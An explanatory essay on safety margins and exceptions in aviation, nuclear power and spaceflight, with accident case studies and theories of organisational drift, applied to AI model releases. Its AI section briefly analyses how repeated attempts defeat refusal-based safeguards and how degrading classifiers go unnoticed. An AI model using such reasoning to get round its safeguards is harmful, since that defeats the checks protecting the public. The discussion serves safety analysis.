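Airliners have so much duplicated equipment that something is often out of order, and grounding every such aircraft would be impractical. Airlines therefore use a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be broken on a particular aircraft and the conditions under which it may still fly. According to NATA (2024), an American aviation trade association, the manufacturer first produces a master list, which the regulator approves when it certifies the aircraft type. Each airline then adapts the master list to its own aircraft and operations, and needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to use the result. The FAA's *AC 120-125* describes an acceptable way to develop and use a list.

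In the European format, in EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), a typical entry lists the item, the time allowed for repair, the number installed, the number that must work before departure, and any remarks. For example, an aircraft with two units of a device might be allowed to depart with only one working if the crew follows an extra procedure.

The repair time depends on the item's category. Aviatize, a seller of aviation software, gives the standard intervals as 3 days for category B, 10 for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A item has its own limit. If a mechanic finds a broken category B item on a Monday, the airline has until the end of Thursday to repair it.

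Airline staff apply the list under pressure, often with passengers waiting at the gate. But the manufacturer and the regulator already decided whether the aircraft is safe without the item, at a time when no flight depended on the answer. If an item the aircraft needs is not on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground.

### Outage times at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have similar time limits in their operating licences. A plant usually has at least two emergency diesel generators to power its safety systems if it loses outside electricity. If one generator fails, the plant may keep running for an "allowed outage time", traditionally 72 hours, while staff repair it. If the generator still isn't working by then, the operators must begin shutting down the reactor.

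A plant can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, for a longer outage time if it shows that the extra risk is small. The calculation uses the estimated yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core with all the equipment working, $f_0$, and the higher frequency while the generator is out of service, $f_1$. An outage of length $T$ adds a probability of about

$$(f_1 - f_0)\,T.$$

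Suppose the frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year normally and 5 in 100,000 with one generator out. A 14-day outage then adds

$$(5 - 2) \times 10^{-5} \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6},$$

slightly more than one in a million. The commission's guidance treats an increase below one in a million as small for a single outage, so this plant could justify about 12 days.

The plant could also reduce the risk during the outage, for example by postponing work on the other generator and on the power lines. If that brought $f_1$ down to 4 in 100,000, the full 14 days would add only about 0.8 in a million. Engineers can use the same calculation to work out how much longer an outage can last with such measures in place. The guidance also covers the increase in average yearly risk, because many outages, each just under the limit, could add up to a large risk over a year.

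All this depends on $f_0$ and $f_1$, which engineers estimate from models of the plant and long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. The estimates can be wrong, particularly for rare combinations of failures. But both sides can examine the same model, so when they disagree about the outage time, they can argue about particular numbers in it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

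British safety law addresses how much more an organisation must do once it has met the basic limit. It requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" and divides risks into three bands. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are no longer reasonable.

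The test of what is reasonable comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An employer could refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The British test can require a safety measure that costs more than its benefit, because it exempts a site only when the cost is *grossly* disproportionate. For example, a guard rail that halved each of 100 workers' yearly chance of death, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, would prevent an expected 0.05 deaths over 20 years. If analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the rail if it cost £250,000. The British test would probably still require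 it, since a cost two and a half times the benefit may well not be grossly disproportionate. The law sets no fixed multiplier, though regulators expect a larger one where the risk is higher.

Time counts as a sacrifice under this test, so a company may argue that a precaution would take too long. But the delay would have to be far out of proportion to the risk, and a missed launch date would not be enough by itself.

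### What the sound procedures share

Five features recur in these procedures. They have a stated limit, an estimate of the added risk, measures to compensate for it, a date or event that ends the permission, and a signatory who does not own the schedule. They don't all have every feature in the same form:

| | Stated limit | Estimate of added risk | Compensating measures | End of permission | Who approves |
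|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA structural waiver | Required factor, such as 1.4 | Written risk assessment | Another way to verify strength | Covers one case and sets no precedent | Technical authority |
| Minimum equipment list | Number of items that must work | Manufacturer's analysis, done in advance | Extra procedures and flight restrictions | 3, 10 or 120 days, or a limit set for the item | Regulator, in advance |
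| Nuclear outage time | Equipment required by the licence | Added probability of core damage | Keeping related equipment in service | Hours or days | Regulator, in advance |
| Reasonably practicable | Highest tolerable risk | Risk that each further precaution would remove | Every precaution short of gross disproportion | No fixed date | The operator, who must justify it to regulators and courts |

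The British rule differs from the others because the operator makes the first decision and the rule sets no expiry date. It partly compensates by putting the burden of proof on the operator. As the shuttle waivers show, an exception with neither an expiry date nor another check in its place usually stays in force because nobody has a reason to reopen it.

The compensating measures also have to address the same risk as the estimate. Extra inspections of a different part would not make the cracked bracket any stronger. Some industries do accept trade-offs between separate risks under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which allows a new risk if the organisation has reduced other risks by at least as much. To apply it, the organisation has to measure both risks on a common scale.

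### What carries over to AI releases

The US aviation industry expresses its safety limit as a probability of harm. The FAA allows a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers instead state their limits as capability thresholds. These are only a proxy for risk, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, because they leave out factors such as how many people are trying to misuse the model.

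The margin formula also needs load and strength in the same units, and nobody has agreed what either would be for a model. It is easy to write down something that looks right. With a factor of 1.4, the earlier invented example, in which the model scored 12% against a limit of 20%, gives

$$\frac{20}{1.4 \times 12} - 1 = +0.19,$$

almost the same margin as the bracket had at first. But the bracket's 1.4 rests on long experience with metal under loads that engineers can measure. Nothing comparable supports 1.4 for a success rate. A model that completes twice as many test tasks is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and it might be no more dangerous at all if every real attack depends on a step that it still cannot do.

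NASA's conditions for using its safety factors are also hard to meet for AI models. A test of a metal part applies the same kind of force that the part will meet in flight, whereas a set of hacking exercises only resembles real attacks. Users can give a released model tools that its testers never tried. People who want to misuse a model also look for the weakest point in its safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise with physical forces such as wind.

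Safeguards are the natural counterpart of compensating measures, but their strength is difficult to state without saying how hard someone will attack them. Take the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra. If an attacker could keep trying, and each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%.$$

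Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards may block the attacker's account well before the tenth attempt. The calculation still shows that a refusal rate does not measure strength in the engineering sense, because a safeguard that stops a casual user can fail against one who keeps trying.

Estimates of the risk that an AI model adds are at an early stage. Many developers now judge "marginal risk", the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Nuclear engineers compare a plant with itself in full working order, but Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers using several different baselines, including the company's previous model and its competitors' models. If the baseline is always the previous model, and each release may be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can rise a long way without any single step looking large. NASA tries to prevent this kind of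 drift by refusing to treat waivers as precedents.

Ziosi and colleagues describe one method for making more careful estimates. Researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate how each would go without AI, use test scores as rough indicators of how AI changes the steps, and combine the results. They have applied it to nine kinds of cybersecurity risk. The weak point is the data because, unlike with diesel generators, there is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes to check the estimates against.

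Developers can still allow for particular errors without knowing the overall risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin that covers three: tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, abilities that improve after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. This resembles the European space standard, which uses separate factors for different sources of uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often omit such a margin.

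One modest allowance can change a decision. In the invented example, the upper end of the interval around the model's score was 17.2%. If the testers thought better elicitation might raise the success rate by a quarter, the upper end would become 21.5%, which is over the limit. The developer would have to judge how large the allowance should be, but could write it down before the test and explain it afterwards.

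The remaining features, an end date and an independent signatory, need no measure of load or strength. The closest thing to an end date in AI is a regular retest of the model's abilities, such as the six-month interval Anthropic adopted in 2024. A retest makes a particular permission lapse only if the developer's rules provide for it. An airline, by contrast, has ten days to repair a category C item before it loses permission to fly with that item out of service.

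OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the signatory is its internal advisory group. The group's place inside the company is not a problem in itself, since NASA's technical authorities also work for NASA. But the Columbia board recommended an authority with its own funding, no responsibility for the schedule, and sole power to grant exceptions. Even an expert, well-intentioned advisory group lacks that sole power if the executives who want the launch can go ahead without its signature.

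## What happened when organisations proceeded with a margin they knew was reduced?

NASA had written limits, formal reviews and a waiver procedure when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died. For years, NASA and one of its contractors had known that seals in the booster rockets were suffering damage that the design did not allow for. NASA later faced similar decisions about the shuttle Columbia and two newer spacecraft, and the US nuclear regulator faced one about a power plant in Ohio.

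### Challenger's seals

Workers assembled each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. Putty kept hot gas away from the rings.

A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. The opening could leave the second ring loose. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, soon called the design unacceptable, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not think the opening would cause significant problems.

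By December 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the backup might not work, and they reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so NASA granted a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection.

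Hot gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated how deep the erosion could get and compared it with the depth that an O-ring had survived in the laboratory. NASA accepted this comparison as a reason to keep flying.

| | Depth of erosion, inches |
|---|---|
| Allowed by the original design | 0 |
| Worst found on a joint between segments (1981) | 0.053 |
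| Deepest that Thiokol thought possible (1984) | 0.090 |
| Simulated erosion with which a ring still sealed (1984) | 0.095 |
| Deepest cut with which a ring still sealed (later tests) | 0.125 |
| Found on a ring at a booster's nozzle (1985) | 0.171 |

The ring in the last row came from a flight in April 1985. It had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the second ring behind it. Thiokol had assumed that the first ring would seal when it set its limit of 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint, which in principle bars flights until engineers have fixed a problem or have good reason to think it will not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

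Some of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test for leaks. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure, but this also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the rings. The share of flights with trouble at the nozzle joints rose from 12% at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about this effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

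In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later said that closing it was a mistake.

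### The night of 27 January

NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch several times, most recently on 27 January 1986 because of crosswinds. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, the booster O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past them.

Thiokol had since measured how quickly a rubber ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The rings had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition.

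On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Their evidence was incomplete. A flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind the rings, and two laboratory tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint, had gone well. Marshall's managers asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the seals, to quantify the danger, and he could not. Marshall's George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy recalled objecting that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

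NASA's launch rules set a minimum air temperature, which Mulloy gave as 31°F in testimony to the Presidential Commission, but no minimum temperature for the seals.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. During the break, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued with NASA's managers there that the motor was not qualified below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald thought this interpretation made no sense, because so much propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold even if other parts of the motor did not.

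In Thiokol's private discussion in Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had officially stopped relying on the second ring three years earlier.

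The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund said Thiokol normally had to show its motor was ready to fly, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, especially since damaged seals had held before.

Few people outside the call could correct the mistake. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell the managers above him about the disagreement. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

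### A safety factor of three

On the cold flight in 1985, gas eroded a ring a third of a radius deep. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman objected to this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report.

Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry. The bridge still stands, but its design has failed, because something the designers did not understand has already happened. Nobody at NASA could explain why some joints eroded and others did not, so NASA had no good reason to rule out erosion three times deeper the next time.

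The size of the factor also depended on the comparison. Dividing the 0.125-inch cut by the worst erosion on a joint between segments, 0.053 inches, gives 2.4. Dividing the 1984 test result by the erosion that Thiokol thought possible gives only 1.06. For comparison, the margin formula for spacecraft structures, with NASA's usual factor of 1.4 for metal, would give

$$\frac{0.095}{1.4 \times 0.090} - 1 = -0.25.$$

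Even the later figure of 0.125 inches gives a margin of −0.01. (This is only an illustration, because NASA had no factor for eroding rubber. The rubber was not supposed to erode.)

Thiokol based its predictions on a curve that engineers had fitted to data, and Feynman pointed out that some of the data lay at twice the value of the curve. Erosion of 0.180 inches, twice the predicted 0.090, would therefore have been unsurprising. That is much deeper than the cut that a ring had survived.

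### How large was the risk?

The managers on the call compared the temperatures of flights that had come back with damage. The temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The managers should also have looked at the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage or other signs of hot gas at the joints between segments, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

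One booster set from the warmer group sank before anyone could inspect it, which leaves 23 flights, 7 of them with trouble. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{23}{4}} = \frac{35}{8855} \approx 0.004,$$

or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since the dividing line between warm and cold comes from looking at the results. But it is hard to dismiss a pattern that strong, particularly when laboratory tests had shown that cold rubber responded slowly.

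Statisticians who later analysed these 23 launches estimated that the chance of catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is rough because it required extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Still, waiting for warmer weather would apparently have removed most of the risk.

Even at 60°F, the estimate is one disaster in 50 flights. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Managers who believed the lower estimate would have found the engineers' warning extreme.

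### Columbia

Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank on most flights. NASA's original requirements did not permit this, because engineers had not designed the heat shield to withstand debris. In a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a researcher recalls hearing concerns about the shield's tiles as early as 1988 from NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts.

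NASA's shuttles kept returning with minor damage that workers could repair, and managers gradually reclassified foam strikes as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of a shuttle's boosters. NASA ordered a study but flew two more missions before the study was finished.

Columbia flew the second of those missions, launching on 16 January 2003. Film of the launch showed foam hitting the left wing. Engineers wanted military images of the wing in orbit to see whether it had a hole, but mission managers stopped the effort to get them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing its seven crew members.

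NASA had set a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a connecting module that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. Its leadership had staked its credibility on that date, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to it. The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that the date had influenced many decisions before the shuttle's launch, and might have subtly affected how managers dealt with the foam. Declaring foam a danger to the crew would have meant delaying the flights leading up to the module's launch.

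As in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. This time they were asking for images, a much smaller request than postponing a launch. The images would not have delayed anything unless they showed damage, and they might have given NASA time to attempt a repair or a rescue, although neither was certain to work.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, inspectors at an American nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through the reactor head, the thick steel lid of the vessel containing the reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned a different plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. An additional shutdown would have been expensive.

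NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, then agreed to let it run until 16 February, about six weeks past the original date. In return, FirstEnergy would run the reactor slightly cooler to slow the growth of any cracks, and take steps to keep its emergency equipment available.

When the plant shut down, inspectors did find cracked nozzles. In early March one of them moved while workers were repairing it, which led them to a cavity beside it in the reactor head. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have rapidly lost cooling water, and the plant's emergency systems would have had to prevent damage to the core.

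This decision looks much better on paper than the shuttle decisions. The NRC was independent of the plant's owner, estimated the additional risk, required compensating measures, and set a new end date. However, its estimate covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the head itself. One of the compensating measures was to run the reactor slightly cooler, which could not replace the steel already lost.

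The NRC did not have a full picture of the signs of corrosion, which included rust-coloured deposits on the head and filters that repeatedly clogged. FirstEnergy acknowledged in a 2006 settlement that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator about earlier inspections. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the company's costs.

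Nobody was hurt. The cavity had been growing for years before the regulator set its December deadline, so the extra six weeks caused only a small part of the damage. But they prolonged the risk of an accident, and the regulator could not judge that risk properly because it did not know the reactor's condition.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried a crew in June 2024, when it took two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA launched it with a known helium leak, which engineers considered small enough to manage. Some Starliner thrusters had also failed on an earlier uncrewed flight, and nobody had established the full cause. After the launch, more leaks appeared, and five of the 28 small thrusters that steered the capsule failed as it approached the station. Four later recovered.

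The astronauts had planned to stay about eight days. Over the summer, ground tests suggested that heat was making a small seal in the thrusters swell, which restricted the flow of propellant. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the crew home safely. NASA's engineers could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave on the return, and on 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The astronauts stayed on the station until a SpaceX capsule brought them home in March 2025.

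NASA had to reorganise other missions, and Boeing was publicly embarrassed. But NASA could choose the alternative without anyone having to prove that Starliner would fail. Bill Nelson, who then led NASA, mentioned both lost shuttles when he announced the decision.

Starliner landed safely without a crew in September 2024, and its two astronauts would probably have been fine aboard. NASA's decision in August to keep them off was still reasonable, because nobody could have known then how the landing would go, and an unnecessary wait was far less serious than two deaths.

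NASA's later investigation was more critical of the rest of the mission. In February 2026 the agency classified the mission as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, said that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The launch therefore looks more like the shuttle cases than the return does. Before the launch, NASA accepted a problem it did not fully understand. It became more cautious once the problem had grown and another spacecraft was available.

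### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Its heat shield was meant to wear away gradually as it charred, but charred pieces broke off in more than 100 places. By then the next capsule already had a heat shield of the same basic design, and replacing it would have delayed Artemis II, the first Artemis mission with astronauts, for a long time.

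Engineers spent about two years investigating why pieces of Orion's heat shield had come off during Artemis I. They concluded that gas had formed inside the shield as the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose briefly and then made its final descent. The gas could not escape, so it cracked the outer layer. The engineers reproduced the cracking in a test facility and examined what would happen if larger pieces came off. Measurements from Artemis I indicated that the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature.

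In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the heat shield but change the re-entry path to shorten the stage that had caused the damage. It also planned to use a more permeable version of the material on later capsules. An independent review team supported NASA's explanation of the damage, but Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and a specialist in heat-resistant structures, argued that NASA still could not predict the cracking reliably and should not fly a crew with that shield.

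The four astronauts returned safely in April 2026. NASA's initial inspection found that the heat shield had lost much less charred material than in 2022, as the agency's explanation had predicted.

### Better reasoning, or better luck?

NASA reasoned better about Artemis II than about Challenger, regardless of how the flights turned out. For Artemis II, it had an explanation for the damage, tested that explanation, and changed the flight to address the cause. Challenger's managers had a formula fitted to past erosion, and they launched in conditions that made erosion more likely.

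They would also have found familiar warning signs, such as a known defect, an expensive alternative and an expert who had objected in public. Such objections tend to look more decisive in accident reports than they do before a flight, when managers may hear several, some of them wrong. Managers cannot postpone every launch until all the engineers agree. A more useful test is whether they can answer an objection with evidence about the cause of the problem, rather than only with the fact that earlier flights succeeded.

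The safe return of Artemis II provides little evidence about the size of the risk. A safe return would have been 95% likely if the chance of a fatal failure was 5%, and 99.5% likely if it was 0.5%, so the outcome was almost equally likely in either case. The condition of the heat shield is more informative, because it could have contradicted NASA's explanation even though the crew survived.

If the risk to Challenger's joints was 13%, the shuttle had about a seven in eight chance of surviving the cold. If it had survived, Mulloy and his colleagues could have cited a successful launch at 31°F against the next warning, and the teleconference would probably have become an example of managers resisting an overcautious contractor.

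At Davis-Besse, the NRC had several elements of a sound procedure in place, but it was estimating the wrong danger and relying on a company that had misled it. Other people can check an explicit risk estimate, but the estimate does not protect anyone from a hazard it leaves out.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

All these cases are well known because something went badly wrong or attracted public attention. Mulloy's six waivers, for example, are famous only because the seventh flight failed. Governments rarely investigate a waiver if nothing goes wrong afterwards, and hardly any of the shuttle's 3,233 waivers for critical parts were ever investigated.

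Suppose organisations make 500 careless exceptions to their safety rules, each with a 2% chance of disaster, and 500 careful ones, each with a 0.5% chance. On average, 10 of the careless exceptions and 2 or 3 of the careful ones will end in disaster. Someone who reads only the accident reports will see that most of the disasters followed careless exceptions, but can't calculate how often careless exceptions end in disaster without also counting the 490 or so that turned out fine.

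People inside these organisations see a different and equally misleading sample, because most of them have watched many exceptions end well and have never experienced a disaster. This makes careless exceptions look safe, since even when each one carries a 2% risk of disaster, a long run of them will usually succeed. AI developers could be similarly misled if they release several models on thin margins and see no serious harm.

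Near misses help fill the gap, but they too are discovered partly by chance, as the cavity at Davis-Besse was. A better method is to examine decisions without waiting for them to go wrong. Feynman did this with the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to find out whether NASA had been careless only about the booster seals.

He found that NASA had also relaxed its rules for turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps. The original rule, adapted from civil aviation, allowed a part to run for half the time that two test samples had survived, and counted a cracked blade as a failure. After engineers found cracks at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at that same figure instead of half of it, about 690 seconds. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the blades might have cracked well before the new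 limit.

NASA defended the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA also began counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely, arguing that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but doubted that NASA knew it well enough. Engineers were already testing a new blade design that had not yet cracked. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing a crew to its main engines.

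## Why do capable organisations let margins shrink?

The managers who relaxed NASA's rule on cracked turbine blades may have known they were putting the shuttle at risk, or they may have come to believe the cracks were harmless. The difference matters because the threat of punishment can deter people who knowingly take a risk but has little effect on people who see no danger.

### Gamblers or believers

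Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that the American sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers and engineers had gradually redefined how much damage was acceptable, and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. She called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a safety norm come to count as normal when none is followed by disaster. Vaughan studied corporate misconduct and had expected to find it at NASA, as early press coverage suggested. She reached her conclusion after working through 122,000 pages of NASA material and 160 interviews from the official inquiry, as well as interviews of her own.

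Vaughan, in *System Effects*, compares Challenger with Columbia and describes how the warnings looked to people at the time. Every shuttle mission came back with anomalies on many parts, so an anomaly alone alarmed nobody. Sometimes a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again (the cold before the January 1985 flight would be an example). Other damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

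NASA also had to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress, which left little time to analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Formal pre-launch reviews did not help much, because the senior officials depended on the project's own engineers for information. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", which can happen without anyone hiding anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the eroding seals and the falling foam, she writes, but the people responsible for oversight could not see how serious these problems were. Managers had also followed all the rules, so they felt that they had done everything possible.

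Vaughan points out that NASA stopped flying when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engines. This is evidence that there were risks managers would not take, but a calculating gambler would also stop when the odds looked bad enough. Managers' beliefs about the odds are more informative. Suppose a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay. At the working engineers' estimate of 1 disaster in 100 flights, the expected loss from launching is ten times the loss from a delay, so a manager who accepts that figure should wait. At management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only a hundredth of the loss from a delay. If harsh penalties made a disaster ten times worse for the manager, that fraction would rise to a tenth, and the manager would still launch.

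The Columbia board did use the word "gambling", but in a sense close to Vaughan's. In a passage quoted in Idle Words' *Physics 2, Business Administration 0* (2003), the board describes programmes that accept less money or a faster schedule than their engineers think reasonable. Each concession adds a little risk, until managers lose track of the total and are gambling without knowing it.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years of accepted seal erosion better than it fits the evening before the Challenger launch. That evening, in the Presidential Commission's view, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a customer, which looks more like a deliberate choice. But the managers could point to years of damaged seals that had held, which made the choice easier than it should have been.

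### Drifting towards an unseen boundary

Vaughan explains how people reinterpret warnings. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, was more interested in why working practice moves towards danger at all. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes a workplace as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the work is more than people can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

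Within the limits set by cost, workload and safety, people have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they constantly try small variations. Rasmussen compares these to the random movement of molecules in a gas, but they tend in one direction because managers reward cheaper methods and workers prefer easier ones. These pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overwork, and therefore towards the safety boundary. People notice rising costs and tiredness every day, but they may not notice the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

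Backup protections make that boundary harder to see. If a hazard has to get past several defences, weakening one of them usually has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has two independent defences, each of which fails 1% of the time, and a dangerous event tests them ten times a year. Both will fail together about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that staff neglect one defence until it fails half the time:

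$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.05 \text{ accidents a year}$$

Even after a fiftyfold increase in risk, an organisation might have only one accident in 20 years, and most of the staff could change jobs before anything happened. Increased risk is similarly hard to notice for an AI developer that relies on refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. If the classifiers get worse, the developer may not notice because the model still refuses harmful requests.

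The people weakening the defences may also work in different departments. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, to decisions about ship design, loading, passenger numbers, docking and timetables. Each group was trying to work efficiently, but how much slack it could safely use depended on what the others were doing. He argues that if the crew had avoided the mistake that set off the accident, another ordinary mistake would probably have caused one later.

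Rasmussen also warns against reading too much into broken rules. Workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why "working to rule" is an effective form of strike. Investigators will therefore find a broken rule after nearly any accident, but they would also have found many on days without one.

His remedy seems to conflict with the engineering practice of setting a generous factor of safety. He says people adapt to a wider margin by using it up, and gives anti-lock car brakes as an example. He thinks it may be safer to operate close to a boundary that everyone can see than to require a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. The two approaches are compatible if engineers recalculate the margin whenever something changes, as NASA's formula requires, because the calculation shows where the boundary is. For AI models, nobody can yet locate the boundary precisely enough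 to operate close to it with confidence.

Rasmussen based his model on field studies and accident reports. The model consists of a diagram and an accompanying argument, and it does not predict how fast a given organisation will drift or whether it will stop in time.

### Trimming until something breaks

Success can speed up the drift. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that repeated successes change what decision-makers believe about their chances next time. Engineers and managers, who have partly different goals, then "fine-tune" the system as they learn from experience. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of success, and Starbuck and Milliken conclude that it continues until a serious failure occurs.

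A small invented example shows how deceptive this can be. A team starts with a 1% chance of failure. After each success it decides that it was being too careful and trims the margin, which raises the chance of failure by one percentage point. The chance of getting through the first 12 attempts is

$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \times \dots \times 0.88 \approx 44\%.$$

If the team had left the margin alone, the chance would have been 89%. A team that has succeeded in all of its first 11 attempts has better evidence of its own skill than ever before, but it has a 12% chance of failing on the twelfth.

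Organisations are sometimes right to reduce margins, since never reducing any would waste a great deal of money and time. But an organisation can't tell from a success alone how much margin was left. A bridge that carries one lorry might have been able to carry ten, or might have been about to collapse. Engineers can find out by measuring the strain in the beams, but the team in the example only counts its successes.

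### Borrowing time from prevention

An organisation can also lose its margin because it no longer has time to maintain it. Repenning and Sterman (2001) reached this conclusion in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, which examined why so few companies benefited from programmes to improve how they worked. The paper drew on more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors.

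In Repenning and Sterman's model, an organisation's capability, meaning how productive it is, builds up when people spend time on improvement and maintenance and wears away when they don't. When output falls short of a target, managers press people to work harder. Once people have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, while capability falls only slowly. Later, output drops below the target again, managers apply more pressure, and people have even less time for this work. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

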